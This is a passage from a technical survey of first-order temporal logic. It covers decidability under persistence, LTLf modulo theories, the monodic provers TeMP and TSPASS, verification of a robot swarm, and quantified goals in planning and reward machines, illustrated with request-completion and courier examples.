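The bound makes verification decidable because the identity of an object matters only through its relations to other objects. De Giacomo and colleagues call the objects that currently satisfy some fluent *active*. If two situations have different active objects but the same relations among them, the procedure can treat both situations as one state.

A warehouse with two storage locations and a dock holds at most three items at once, so we can label the items with three names and give each new arrival a name that is free at the time. A finite system with 34 states, one for each arrangement of the names, can then represent the infinite system. If we record only which locations are full, there are eight states.

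Reusing names has a side effect. Once an item has shipped, a later arrival may get its name, so in the finite system one item appears to leave and return. Suppose that items keep arriving and none ever comes back. The formula

□∀x(Ships(x) → ¬○◇Arrives(x))

is true of the real warehouse but false of the finite system, where only three names are available. A formula that follows an item only while the item is in the warehouse has the same truth value in both.

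This is why a quantified object must persist for as long as a formula refers to it. De Giacomo and colleagues allow "a controlled form of quantification across situations" in a first-order version of the μ-calculus, a logic with fixpoint operators. Quantifiers range over active objects, and a variable can still refer to an object in the next situation only if the object remains active. Checking whether a bounded theory satisfies such a formula is EXPTIME-complete. The result also covers theories that only partly describe the initial situation.

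The same idea works for FO-LTL with persistence, which follows from the definitions. Given a trace of the bounded system, one can rename its objects moment by moment, keeping the name of every object that stays and giving each new object a name that no active object has. At each step, only the objects active before or after it need different names, so a fixed, finite set of names is enough. Every formula that respects persistence has the same truth value on the renamed trace as on the original. One can therefore replace the quantifiers with conjunctions and disjunctions over the names and use ordinary LTL model checking.

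#### What happens without persistence

Allowing formulas to track absent objects would make the problem undecidable, even if only one object is present at a time. This can also be shown directly. Let Here(x) mean that x is the object now present, let each object that appears carry one of finitely many letters, and let the choice of the next object and letter be free. Consider the formula

∃x(Here(x) ∧ ○◇Here(x)) ∧ □∀x∀y(Here(x) ∧ ○Here(y) → □(Here(x) → ○Here(y))).

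Suppose the first object must eventually return, and each object must always be followed by the same object. The objects then appear in a fixed cycle, which can have any length. They can serve as the cells of a Turing machine's tape, shown one at a time, with the letters as their contents. Further conditions relate each cell's letter to its letter in the next round, so that each round represents one step of the machine. A halting run uses only finitely many cells, so some trace satisfies all the conditions and reaches a halting state exactly when the machine halts.

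#### Arrival order and couriers in a bounded system

Arrival order needs only a small change to respect persistence. Let Pending(x) be true from the arrival of x up to and including its completion, and suppose that the assistant completes only pending requests. The rule becomes

□∀x∀y(Pending(x) ∧ ¬Req(x) ∧ Req(y) → ¬(¬Done(x) U Done(y))).

The formula compares y with the requests already waiting when y arrives. Any violation happens while both requests are pending, so both remain active as long as the formula has to track them. Unlike the monodic queue with k positions, the formula does not get longer as the bound grows.

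The separate condition that no request comes in twice has to be dropped, because it refers to requests after the assistant has finished with them. Keeping a permanent list of completed requests would not help, since the list would eventually exceed any bound. Dropping the condition matters little for the arrival-order rule, which treats a completed request that comes back as a new one.

The courier rule works if Carries(x, y) remains true from collection to delivery, since this keeps both the courier and the item active. The bound then limits how many items can be in transit, not how many the couriers deliver over the years. The specification still has to settle what happens when the records drop a courier before the delivery. Replacing ◇Delivers(x, y) with

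Carries(x, y) U (Carries(x, y) ∧ Delivers(x, y))

makes such a loss a violation. Using an implication, so that the duty lapses when either party disappears, would excuse it. For parcels the first reading is surely the one the customer wants.

### Variables that range over data

LTL over finite traces modulo theories keeps an infinite domain but allows only a fixed number of variables to change. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces*, replace the propositions of LTL with first-order formulas over a background theory, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers. The domain, predicates and functions stay the same at every moment, and only the values of the state variables change. The formulas may contain quantifiers, but no temporal operator may appear within a quantifier's scope. This restriction permits □∃y(x = y + y), which requires x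 to be even at every moment, but excludes ∀x □(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)).

The *lookahead terms* ○x and ●x both stand for the value of x at the next moment. They differ only at the end of the trace, where there is no next value. There, an atomic formula containing a strong lookahead term such as ○x is false, while one containing ●x but no strong term is true.

Lookahead makes a version of arrival order expressible for unlimited requests. Suppose that requests get consecutive ticket numbers, and that at most one comes in and at most one is completed between moments. Let *newest* be the last ticket issued and *served* the last one completed. Both start at 0, and the rest of the specification is

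- □(served ≤ newest),
- □(●newest = newest ∨ ●newest = newest + 1), and
- □(●served = served ∨ ●served = served + 1).

The assistant has to complete tickets in numerical order, so the pending requests are always those from served + 1 to newest. These two numbers, served and newest, can therefore represent a queue of any length. If the assistant could complete tickets out of order, such as 2, 5 and 9, the representation would need more variables, and no fixed number of them would be enough for every backlog.

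#### What lookahead adds

To measure the contribution of lookahead, Geatti and colleagues erase the data and keep only which predicates are true at each moment. The formula

x = 0 ∧ □(●x = x + 1 ∧ (∃y(x = y + y) → P(x)))

makes x count the moments and requires P at every even one. After we erase the numbers, what remains is the set of traces in which a proposition p is true at least at all even moments, and propositional LTL cannot define this set.

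If a formula has no lookahead terms, however, what remains is always definable in propositional LTL, because nothing connects the values of the variables at different moments. For a given background structure, the first-order parts of the formula can be true in only certain combinations, which are the same at every moment. We can therefore replace each part with a proposition and exclude the impossible combinations. Different structures may allow different combinations, but there are only finitely many cases, so one LTL formula can cover them all.

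The theorem concerns what remains after the data are removed. A formula without lookahead can still constrain the data themselves, for example by requiring x > y at every moment. But lookahead is necessary if the theory was added to make the order of events depend on stored values.

#### Semi-decidability and finite memory

Lookahead also makes satisfiability undecidable in general. Over the whole numbers, ○x = x + 1 and x = 0 are enough to encode the counter machines from the section on guarded quantifiers. If the background theory is decidable, a program can again try longer and longer traces, using a solver for the theory to check whether suitable values exist. It runs forever only if no trace satisfies the formula. Geatti and colleagues implement such a procedure in a tool called BLACK, which solved satisfiable benchmarks and in some cases recognised unsatisfiable ones.

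Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023), in *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories*, add a rule that stops many of the endless searches. One of their examples, over the rational numbers, is

x < 0 ∧ y = 1 ∧ ((○y > y ∧ ○x ≤ x) U x = y).

The variable y starts above x and keeps rising, while x never rises, so they can never be equal. But no finite part of the search contains a contradiction, because the formula always allows x = y to come a moment later. The new rule summarises the past in a *history constraint*, a formula for the values the variables can have now, given everything that has happened so far. The constraint is equivalent to x < 0 ∧ y > 1 after one step, and still is after two or three. If the remaining obligations are also the same as before and the new constraint implies the old one, continuing cannot help, so the procedure abandons that branch.

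A formula has *finite memory* if it has only finitely many history constraints up to equivalence. For such a formula, the search always ends if the background theory is decidable. The ticket specification does not have finite memory, because the possible values after i steps are those with 0 ≤ served ≤ newest ≤ i, and this set grows with every step.

Finite memory is itself undecidable in general, but five classes of formulas guarantee it:

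- formulas without lookahead terms;
- formulas whose only temporal operators are ◇ and the two forms of "next";
- formulas with *bounded lookback*, where checking a trace requires only a limited amount of information about past values;
- formulas over the rational numbers that, in the conditions they repeat from moment to moment, only compare variables with each other or with constants;
- formulas over the whole numbers whose repeated conditions are limited to certain comparisons and remainders, such as "x and y leave the same remainder on division by 3".

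The new rule always keeps at least one solution of a satisfiable formula, so a program can apply it without knowing whether the formula belongs to any of these classes.

For the tickets, we can enter the fourth class by using rational numbers and replacing the conditions on *served* and *newest* with □(served ≤ ●served) and □(newest ≤ ●newest). The weaker rule on *served* still prevents the assistant from going back to an earlier ticket after completing a later one, but it allows the assistant to skip a ticket forever. The original rule forbids skipping, and any rule that does so needs "+ 1".

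#### Searching for a violation

The courier rule has no comparable encoding with a few counters, since any number of couriers may be carrying items at once. But looking for a violation is easier than stating the rule, because a violation involves only one courier and one item. Let *event*, *courier* and *item* be state variables that describe what happens at each moment, and let a and b be constants whose values the solver may choose. The formula

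◇(event = collect ∧ courier = a ∧ item = b ∧ □¬(event = deliver ∧ courier = a ∧ item = b))

is true when courier a collects item b and never delivers it. Adding it to a description of the system turns the question "can the rule fail?" into a satisfiability problem. Arrival order works the same way, with constants for the two requests whose order is reversed.

The search covers every choice of a and b and eventually finds any violation on a finite trace. It can confirm that there are none only if it terminates, for instance because the system description together with the violation has finite memory. The description can also use only a fixed number of changing variables, alongside data that never change. A read-only database can be of any size, but a list of deliveries in progress has to fit into the variables. With ten slots, each holding a courier and an item, the system again has at most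 ten items in transit at a time.

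## Automated provers for monodic specifications

Listing sets of types can take an impractical amount of memory, so the provers TeMP and TSPASS use *clausal temporal resolution* instead. This method rewrites a specification as short clauses and derives further clauses from them until a contradiction appears or nothing new follows. To prove a property, one adds its negation to the specification and looks for a contradiction. The formulas may contain predicates and rigid constants, but not equality or functions.

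### Four kinds of clause

The method dates from 2003, when *Monodic temporal resolution* showed how to convert any monodic formula into a normal form with four parts:

- The *initial* part contains first-order sentences that are true at moment 0.
- The *universal* part contains first-order sentences that are true at every moment.
- The *step* part contains clauses such as P(x) → ○Q(x), with one unary predicate on each side.
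- The *eventuality* part contains clauses such as ◇P(x), which apply to every object at every moment.

The predicates in the last two parts may be negated, and propositions may replace them. The conversion preserves satisfiability and increases the length of the formula at most linearly.

Suppose the assistant has two rules:

- □∀x(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)), so it eventually completes every request, and
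- □∀x(Blocked(x) → □¬Done(x)), so it never completes a request once that request is blocked.

If a blocked request comes in at the start, the assistant cannot obey both rules. To convert the second rule, we introduce a predicate Shut, which is true of every blocked request, remains true from then on, and excludes Done. For the first rule we introduce Wait, which becomes true if a request comes in and is not complete at that moment, and stays true at least until the request is complete. The eventuality ◇¬Wait(x) then ensures that nothing waits forever. We also introduce Next, which means "complete or still waiting", because a step clause can have only one predicate on the right.

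| Part | Clauses |
|---|---|
| initial | ∃x(Req(x) ∧ Blocked(x)) |
| universal | ∀x(Blocked(x) → Shut(x)) |
| | ∀x(Shut(x) → ¬Done(x)) |
| | ∀x(Req(x) ∧ ¬Done(x) → Wait(x)) |
| | ∀x(Next(x) → Done(x) ∨ Wait(x)) |
| step | Shut(x) → ○Shut(x) |
| | Wait(x) → ○Next(x) |
| eventuality | ◇¬Wait(x) |

### Refuting the two rules

No single step clause contradicts the eventuality, so we merge the two by joining their left-hand sides and their right-hand sides:

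Shut(x) ∧ Wait(x) → ○(Shut(x) ∧ Next(x)).

If an object is Shut and Next, it is not Done, because it is Shut, and it must then be Wait, because it is Next. The right-hand side of the merged clause therefore implies the left-hand side, so the clause applies again at every later moment. The object also remains Wait throughout, which the eventuality forbids.

A merged clause like this is a *loop*. A loop can also consist of several merged clauses, provided that each right-hand side excludes what the eventuality requires and implies that at least one of the left-hand sides is true. Since an object that enters a loop never fulfils the eventuality, no object may enter it. The calculus therefore adds

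∀x ¬(Shut(x) ∧ Wait(x))

to the universal part. But the initial part provides an object that is both. It is Blocked, so it is Shut and not Done, and since it has just come in without being Done, it is also Wait. This contradiction completes the refutation, which holds for any number of requests because it never mentions how many there are.

Merging takes more work when the fate of one object depends on another. Suppose the assistant completes nothing while there is an emergency, and emergencies never end, so that Emergency(y) → ○Emergency(y). We cannot join this clause directly to one about x, because the emergency may be a different request. The calculus first derives the closed clause

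∃y Emergency(y) → ○∃y Emergency(y),

and then merges it with the clause for Wait:

Wait(x) ∧ ∃y Emergency(y) → ○(Next(x) ∧ ∃y Emergency(y)).

This is again a loop, so nothing may wait while there is an emergency. There are similar closed clauses for named objects and, over constant domains, for statements about all objects. *Deciding monodic fragments by temporal resolution* (Hustadt, Konev and Schmidt, 2005) omits the clauses about all objects when the domain can grow, because a new object need not satisfy them.

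Another rule applies when the right-hand side of a closed merged clause contradicts the universal part. The left-hand side can then never be true, so the calculus adds its negation. With a separate copy of each eventuality for each constant, the rules derive a contradiction from every unsatisfiable monodic specification.

Every derivation is finite because a specification has only finitely many merged clauses. The monodic fragment as a whole is still undecidable, and Hustadt and colleagues explain that the difficulty lies in deciding whether a rule applies. Recognising a loop means checking that one first-order formula implies another, and this check may never end. If the first-order part belongs to a suitable decidable class, all the checks end and the method becomes a decision procedure.

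### TeMP and TSPASS

A finite number of merged clauses can still be far too many. Ten step clauses have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each subset gives a closed clause, and a program may have to merge any collection of these. *Fine-grained* resolution avoids listing them by combining two clauses at a time. In the example, the step clause for Shut and the universal clause Shut(x) → ¬Done(x) give Shut(x) → ○¬Done(x). Combining this with Wait(x) → ○(Done(x) ∨ Wait(x)) gives

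Shut(x) ∧ Wait(x) → ○Wait(x),

which is most of the loop. Each inference is now easy to check, but a derivation may have infinitely many of them. Hustadt and colleagues restrict which parts of a clause the prover may use, and with these restrictions derivations end for several decidable fragments.

*TeMP* (Hustadt, Riazanov and colleagues, 2004) describes the first automatic prover for the monodic fragment. The prover gives every predicate an extra argument for the moment in time, so that step clauses become ordinary first-order clauses, and passes these to the first-order prover Vampire. It alternates between deriving everything that follows from the current clauses and searching for a loop for each eventuality. The specification is unsatisfiable if the prover derives a contradiction, and satisfiable if a full round produces nothing new.

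TeMP's developers had no standard set of monodic problems to test it on and no other monodic prover to compare it with, so they used random propositional formulas. On these, TeMP was about ten times slower than TRP++, a prover for propositional LTL. They attribute the difference to the overhead of communicating with Vampire. The test shows little about how TeMP performs on specifications with quantifiers.

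TeMP's design also cannot guarantee *fair* derivations, in which every possible inference eventually takes place, as Ludwig and Hustadt point out in *Implementing a Fair Monodic Temporal Logic Prover* (2010). If the first stage of a round never ends, for instance, TeMP never starts searching for loops and can miss a contradiction that a loop would have revealed. Their prover, TSPASS, extends the first-order prover SPASS and does guarantee fairness.

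Both provers assume expanding domains. Their refutations also hold for constant domains, since a domain that never grows is a special case. However, a specification they report as satisfiable may be satisfiable only if new objects appear over time.

### Exactly one state per process

A process in a protocol is always in exactly one of its states. Ordinary clauses can express this, but *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* (2007) builds it into the logic. The specifier groups some of the unary predicates into fixed sets, and at every moment each object satisfies exactly one predicate from each set. This constraint does not limit how many objects satisfy a predicate, so it does not cause the undecidability that comes with counting objects.

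Such a set reduces the number of possible types. Nine independent predicates allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but nine mutually exclusive ones, of which one must be true, allow only nine. For sets of sizes N₁, …, Nₙ and m other predicates, the paper proves that satisfiability for monadic monodic formulas in normal form takes time at most

2^(c · N₁ · … · Nₙ · 2ᵐ)

for some constant c. Without the sets, the same procedure can take doubly exponential time, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

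In the paper's broadcast protocol, where processes have to agree on a bit, each process has four states and five possible actions, including idling. Two more predicates record which messages the process has received. This allows 4 × 5 × 2² = 80 combinations per process, compared with 2¹¹ = 2,048 if all eleven predicates were independent. But helper predicates such as Wait usually don't belong to any set, and each one doubles the number of combinations, so a specification with many eventualities can lose much of the benefit.

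The paper reports no prover runs or timings for this protocol and leaves implementation to future work. Fisher, Konev and Lisitsa had already used automated proofs in monodic logic to verify, for any number of processors, cache coherence protocols, which keep copies of shared data consistent. They assumed that all processors act in step and that messages arrive instantly. The 2007 paper calls this kind of verification "expensive" but gives no timings for it either.

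### A swarm of foraging robots

Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher's *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours* (2009) reports prover timings for a swarm of robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. Every robot follows the same cycle of nine phases, such as resting, walking at random, grabbing food and depositing it. The model represents each phase as a unary predicate and each robot as an object. It leaves out the robots' positions and how they avoid collisions. It also uses predicates such as "the search time is over", which must become true again and again, instead of counting time.

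The aim was to prove that every robot deposits food infinitely often. The specification assumes that a robot walking at random will eventually find food before its search time runs out, and the proof depends on an assumption of this kind. In a variant with one robot and no such assumption, the robot can return to the nest infinitely often without ever bringing food.

With separate propositions for each robot and each item of food, the proofs quickly became slow. TRP++ took 1.8 seconds to show that every item is grabbed infinitely often with one robot and two items, and 24.6 seconds with two robots and two items. With two robots and three items, it had not finished after ten minutes on a desktop PC of the time. Behdenna and colleagues then switched to monodic formulas and TSPASS, which removed the limit on the number of robots:

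| Is this possible, with any number of robots? | Food items not modelled | Two food items |
|---|---|---|
| Some robot never deposits food | no, 0.34 s | no, 0.46 s |
| Some robot eventually stops depositing food for good | no, 0.86 s | no, 0.57 s |
| Some robot deposits food infinitely often | yes, 0.54 s | no answer after 10 minutes |
| Item 1 never reaches the nest | not applicable | no, 1.15 s |

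The two columns are not directly comparable because the model with food items replaces several assumptions with a simpler, stronger one, that every robot grabs food infinitely often.

#### Adding food to the model

Robots could be objects without any difficulty, but treating food the same way led outside the monodic fragment. A robot that has grabbed an item keeps it until it deposits it:

□∀x∀y(Robot(x) ∧ Food(y) ∧ Holds(x, y) ∧ ¬Deposits(x) → ○Holds(x, y)).

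This is the same problem as keeping a request with its worker. Behdenna and colleagues replace Holds with one unary predicate for each item, Holds₁(x) and Holds₂(x). The swarm can then have any number of robots, but only a fixed number of items.

The rule that two robots cannot hold the same item was also difficult to express, because the prover does not accept equality. The specification instead uses a predicate for "x and y are different" and states it for each pair of named robots. Nothing makes the predicate true of unnamed robots, so the rule is weaker than intended. Refutations are still valid, as with any weakened rule, but a satisfying trace might include two unnamed robots holding the same item at once.

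#### Unanswered questions

With two food items, TSPASS refuted 11 of the 19 statements that Behdenna and colleagues tried, each in under 1.2 seconds. It gave no answer within ten minutes for the other eight, all of which they expected to be satisfiable. They explain that a prover may find a contradiction early but must exhaust the search to conclude that there is none.

The missing answers also matter for the proofs. The second row of the table shows that every robot deposits food infinitely often in every trace that satisfies the specification. Some robot can therefore do so exactly when the specification has a satisfying trace that contains a robot. TSPASS did not determine whether such a trace exists, so it did not rule out a contradictory specification, which would imply every property. For the model without food items, TSPASS's positive answers do rule out a contradiction.

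A small slip can cause such a contradiction. In one published clause, a robot holds an item exactly when it is grabbing food, depositing food or *moving to food*, but the accompanying text for the propositional version has *moving home* in place of *moving to food*. The printed clause contradicts the others, because a robot that grabs an item must still hold it at the next moment, when it is moving home. The TSPASS input probably contained the intended clause, because with the printed one TSPASS would likely have refuted the remaining eight statements quickly too.

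For an assistant's rulebook, these results suggest that a prover can quickly find a conflict between rules, even with unlimited requests, but can be slow to confirm that there is none. TSPASS can automatically construct a satisfying trace only for propositional formulas, so one practical check is to fix a set of two or three requests, convert the rules to propositional LTL and look for a satisfying trace.

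### The age of the tools

The measurements are old, from 2004 for TeMP and 2009 for TSPASS. Faster computers would shorten the times, but users would still have to list the food items, and the times would still grow with each new item.

The developers released TSPASS for x86 Linux under the GNU General Public License. Its README has an undated change log that ends at version 0.95, although the same file gives 0.94 as the latest version. The last entries record bug fixes in the handling of constants and eventualities, and the most recent publication listed in the file is from 2010. MaRDI, a research-data initiative for mathematics, lists later papers that cite the prover, including one on systems with a leader and any number of followers, but neither its entry nor the README gives any sign of current development. Anyone who wants to use TSPASS today should expect to compile old source code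 and test the prover on small specifications with known answers before relying on it.

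## Quantified specifications in planning and reinforcement learning

A prover determines whether a specification can be satisfied, but a planner or learner has to produce behaviour that satisfies it. Planners and learners usually work with one environment and the objects that appear in it, so they can often evaluate quantifiers that would make satisfiability undecidable. Their task can still be hard, because the number of situations an agent has to distinguish can grow very quickly with the number of objects.

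### Quantified goals in planning

In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (1998), Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza allowed quantifiers in planning goals. Their quantifiers are bounded, so ∀[x: Req(x)] φ ranges only over the objects that satisfy Req in the current state, which must be finite in number. The planner searches forwards and progresses the goal through each state it reaches, replacing the quantifier with one copy of φ per object. If the goal is □∀[x: Req(x)] ◇Done(x) and requests a and b come in, the rest of the plan must also satisfy ◇Done(a) ∧ ◇Done(b). Goals about pairs of objects work the same way, because the planner evaluates them only on fully described states.

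The planner still has to be given a and b when it plans. Kartik Talamadupula and colleagues dropped this requirement around 2010 for a search-and-rescue robot. Their "open world quantified goals" cover objects that the robot may find, such as injured people in a building. The planner provisionally assumes that there is someone to find, plans the search, and replans when the robot finds a person.

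An agent that shares its environment with others needs a policy instead of a fixed plan. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, compute policies for programs in Golog, an agent programming language based on the situation calculus. The policy must make the choices that the program leaves open so that a temporal formula is true whatever the environment does. The environment can act any number of times before the agent gets a turn, but the method assumes that the agent eventually gets one.

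The problem is undecidable in general. Hofmann and Claßen make it decidable with three restrictions:

- The first-order part uses the two-variable fragment with counting.
- The rules for which objects an action affects do not depend on one another in a circle.
- Every action in the program names its objects, as in "load dish 1 in room 2".

Dropping any one of these three makes even verification undecidable. With all three, the method can group the infinitely many possible worlds into finitely many classes. It combines each class with what remains of the program and the formula, then solves the result as a game.

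The temporal formulas contain quantifiers only inside sentences about a single moment. In one example, a robot collects dirty dishes that people leave in various rooms, and its goal is ◇□¬∃x∃y DirtyDish(x, y), where DirtyDish(x, y) means that dirty dish x is in room y. On a finite trace, this requires only that no room has a dirty dish at the end. In the other example, a robot moves boxes between shelves and may accidentally drop one. The goal for box b₁ and shelf s₂ is

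◇∀x(In(x, b₁) → ¬Broken(x) ∧ At(x, s₂)).

Here ∀ ranges over any number of unnamed objects in the box, some of which may be fragile. The robot can protect them all by adding bubble wrap before it lifts the box. But no formula of this kind can refer to the same unnamed object at different times, because its temporal operators never apply to a subformula with a free variable.

The running times, measured on a laptop, rise steeply with the number of named objects:

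| Problem | Time to find a policy |
|---|---|
| 1 room, 1 dish | 2.6 s |
| 1 room, 2 dishes | 155.4 s |
| 1 room, 3 dishes | no answer after 2 hours |
| 2 rooms, 1 dish | 69.0 s |
| 2 rooms, 2 dishes | no answer after 2 hours |
| 3 rooms, 1 dish | 1,885.7 s |
| 1 box | 11.8 s |
| 2 boxes | 13,328.9 s |
| 3 boxes | no answer after 4 hours |

The game has 162 positions with one box and 7,584 with two. Hofmann and Claßen attribute much of this growth to symmetry, because the method considers every order of handling the boxes even though each box needs the same treatment and the order doesn't matter. They leave detecting such symmetries to future work.

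*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns rules containing variables. It works backwards through an example plan, collects the facts and goals that matter for each action, and replaces the objects in them with variables. For example, a plan that moves box 1 to its shelf can give a rule for moving any box. One of the main conditions for such rules to work with any number of objects is that the agent can achieve the parts of the goal independently and in any order. The goal "complete every request" meets this condition unless the requests must be completed in order of arrival.

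### First-Order Reward Machines

An ordinary reward machine has propositions on its edges, so specifying a task about a group of objects requires naming each one. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) puts first-order formulas on the edges instead. The agent moves on a grid of numbered, coloured checkpoints, and Yellow(x) is true at the moment the agent steps on yellow checkpoint x. A typical task is to visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then a goal cell.

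An edge label uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine propositions such as Goal, atoms about named objects such as Green(12), and quantified atoms such as ∃x Blue(x) and ∀x Yellow(x). Each quantifier covers only one atom, so neither ∃x(Yellow(x) ∧ Large(x)) nor ∀x(Req(x) → Done(x)) can be a label.

Read literally, ∀x Yellow(x) would require the agent to stand on all the yellow checkpoints at once. Ardon and colleagues avoid this with a buffer that stores every observation since the machine entered its current state. The label ∀x Yellow(x) is true when the buffer contains a visit to each yellow checkpoint, in any order. All other atoms, including ∃x Blue(x), depend only on the latest observation. The universal label therefore has an implicit temporal operator inside its quantifier, because it means that for each yellow checkpoint, the agent visited it at some moment.

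At every step the machine adds the new observation to the buffer and checks the labels on the outgoing edges. If one is true, the machine changes state and empties the buffer. So in the task "any blue checkpoint, then all the yellow ones", a yellow checkpoint visited before the blue one doesn't count, and the agent has to go back to it.

Under the definition, a universal label stays true until the machine changes state, but in the learning program it is true only at the first moment when the set of visits is complete. This makes no difference if ∀x Yellow(x) is the whole label, since the machine then changes state immediately. But for ∀x Yellow(x) ∧ ∃x Blue(x), the learning program would require the agent to reach a blue checkpoint at the same moment as the last yellow one.

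#### Where the states went

For the task "visit all n yellow checkpoints, then the goal", an ordinary machine needs 2ⁿ + 1 states, one for each set of checkpoints already visited plus an accepting state. For six checkpoints, that is 65 states. The first-order machine needs three states for any n: one for visiting the checkpoints, one for going to the goal, and an accepting state.

The agent still has to know which checkpoints are left, so its policy receives one extra yes-or-no input from the buffer for each yellow checkpoint. These six inputs have 64 combinations and hold the information that used to be in the machine's states. This is still an improvement, because a neural network can take six extra inputs more easily than a learner can discover a machine with 65 states.

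#### Which objects "all" includes

The learner starts with no list of objects. It collects the atoms that appear in its traces, and ∀x Yellow(x) is true once the agent has visited every *known* yellow checkpoint. This is enough in the grid because learning begins with the first successful trace, and the environment reports success only if the agent has visited all the yellow checkpoints, so that trace contains all of them.

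It would not be enough for an assistant with an open-ended stream of requests. Suppose an edge is labelled ∀x Done(x). If a new request comes in during an episode and no trace so far shows it being completed, the machine can change state before the request is done. The same is true of a request that the assistant has always ignored. In effect, the quantifier ranges over a fixed list of names taken from past behaviour.

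To reward the assistant for following its actual rule, ∀x □(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)), a machine would need to store the set of pending requests, adding each one when it arrives and removing it when the assistant completes it. The buffer can't remove individual requests, since it only grows until the machine empties it, and no label can compare the objects of Req with those of Done.

#### Learning the machine

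Ardon and colleagues learn these machines from examples instead of writing them by hand. They use ILASP, a program that finds logical rules consistent with a set of examples. Learning starts from a machine with no edges, and ILASP searches for a new one whenever a successful trace fails to reach the accepting state or an unsuccessful trace reaches it. ILASP favours the solution with the fewest rules, which makes quantified labels more likely when the examples allow them.

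Reinforcement learning then trains a separate policy for each state of the machine. These policies take turns controlling the agent, and each reward is split equally among those that contributed to it.

The experiments used 12 random seeds and compared the method with one that learns ordinary reward machines. The times below are for the final run of ILASP, the one that found the correct machine:

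| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| all yellow, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| any green except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| any blue, all yellow, number 7, then the goal | no answer after 1 hour | 12.8 s |

The second task is about equally easy for both methods because an existential label replaces several parallel edges with one but saves no states. A universal label does remove states, and the number of candidate machines the learner must consider depends heavily on the number of states. The grid had only two yellow checkpoints in the first and third tasks, but even this small group was enough to make a difference.

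On the first task, both kinds of machine led to an optimal policy, and the first-order machine did so sooner. Standard policy learning without a machine failed. A version with a recurrent network, which can remember past observations, quickly earned a high return but never found the optimal policy. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Ardon and colleagues describe adding extra rewards for progress towards the accepting state in the experiments with machines.

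#### More checkpoints

The transfer experiments reused the machine and policies for two yellow checkpoints in tasks with four and six. The machine and the policy for reaching the goal needed no change, but the policy for visiting the checkpoints had to be retrained. In both cases, the agent learned much faster this way than from scratch.

However, someone has to know in advance which policy to retrain. When Ardon and colleagues retrained all of them, the gain was moderate with four checkpoints and marginal with six. A single policy for the whole machine did not transfer at all. So although a quantified label can describe a task for any number of objects, a policy that performs the task with two may not perform it with six.

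### State conditions as propositions

A first-order reward machine still depends on a labelling function to produce atoms such as Yellow(4). *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) lets the user write these conditions directly in the specification, using LTL over finite traces modulo theories. It leaves out lookahead terms, so no condition can compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step.

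Suppose that a car has to reach a checkpoint and then a parking space at (a, b). With x and y as the car's position, the formula is

◇((x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03² ∧ ○◇((x − a)² + (y − b)² < 0.03²)).

The method replaces each arithmetic condition with a proposition, which gives the ordinary LTL formula ◇(A ∧ ○◇G). A standard translator turns this formula into a DFA. At every step of training, an arithmetic solver checks which of the original conditions the car's position satisfies, and the automaton reads the corresponding propositions. The agent then learns as it would with an ordinary reward machine. By the earlier theorem of Geatti and colleagues, LTL can express everything about the order of events that a formula without lookahead can.

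#### Quantifiers within one moment

If a condition contains quantifiers, the method represents the whole condition as a single proposition and uses the solver to decide whether the condition is true. For real arithmetic, an algorithm can first convert the condition into an equivalent one without quantifiers.

The quantifiers range over the data of the chosen theory, such as the real numbers or the entries of a fixed database. For example, if *item* is a variable for what a robot is holding, ∃w(Weight(item, w) ∧ w < 10) means the robot is holding something with a listed weight below 10. The same condition works for any item in an inventory of any size.

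But a quantified variable still cannot refer to the same object at two different moments, so the assistant's rule is not a formula of this language. To require that each request is itself completed later, the user has to give every request a constant and write a separate formula for each.

Olivieri and colleagues use ∀y∃z(y · z > 0 → z < y) to illustrate their treatment of quantifiers. This condition doesn't mention the state of the environment, and it is always true, because z = 0 makes y · z > 0 false for every y. None of the seven tasks in their experiments contains a quantifier, so the experiments test arithmetic conditions and a way of learning from rare rewards, but not quantification.

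#### Parking and reaching

An agent rewarded only for completing a whole sequence rarely receives a reward, and if it never completes the sequence by chance, it has nothing to learn from. Olivieri and colleagues combine two remedies. *Counterfactual replay*, a reward-machine technique, reuses each experience as if it had occurred in every state of the machine. *Hindsight replay* treats a failed episode as if the agent's goal had been the place where it ended up. The specification represents the goal as explicit constants such as a and b, so the method can change the goal without additional code.

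In the parking environment, the agent controls the speed and steering of a car. Olivieri and colleagues trained each method 20 times on four tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| one checkpoint, then a position | counterfactual replay matches the best methods |
| two checkpoints in any order, then a position | counterfactual replay matches the best methods |
| one checkpoint, then park at the correct angle | counterfactual replay alone falls behind the methods that use hindsight |
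| two checkpoints in any order, then park at the correct angle | only the combination learns a successful policy |

Without either kind of replay, the agent failed completely on both tasks that required the correct angle. Combining the two kinds was the best method or close to it on all four tasks. The evidence for hindsight replay alone is less clear. The paper lists the last task among those where this method performs well, but also states that only the combination learned that task.

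The other environment is a two-jointed robot arm, again tested with 20 runs per method. The arm must move its hand to the left and then to a target. In the second task, the hand must pass close to the arm's base on the way, and in the third, the permitted distance from the target falls from 0.01 to 0.005. No method was clearly best in success rate or total reward. The combination learned faster on the first two tasks and generally lost less reward during training. Its advantage is therefore well supported for the hardest parking task and modest elsewhere.

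#### Visiting two places in any order

The tasks with two checkpoints show what a quantifier across time would contribute. Olivieri and colleagues write "A and B in any order, then G" as a choice between the two possible orders:

◇(A ∧ ○◇(B ∧ ○◇G)) ∨ ◇(B ∧ ○◇(A ∧ ○◇G)).

Six checkpoints would need 720 orders. Since the checkpoints don't overlap, there is a shorter equivalent,

◇(A ∧ ○◇G) ∧ ◇(B ∧ ○◇G),

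because the later of the two visits to G comes after both checkpoints. This version needs only one part for each checkpoint. It is what one gets by listing the objects in ∀x ◇(At(x) ∧ ○◇G), a monodic formula that this language excludes.

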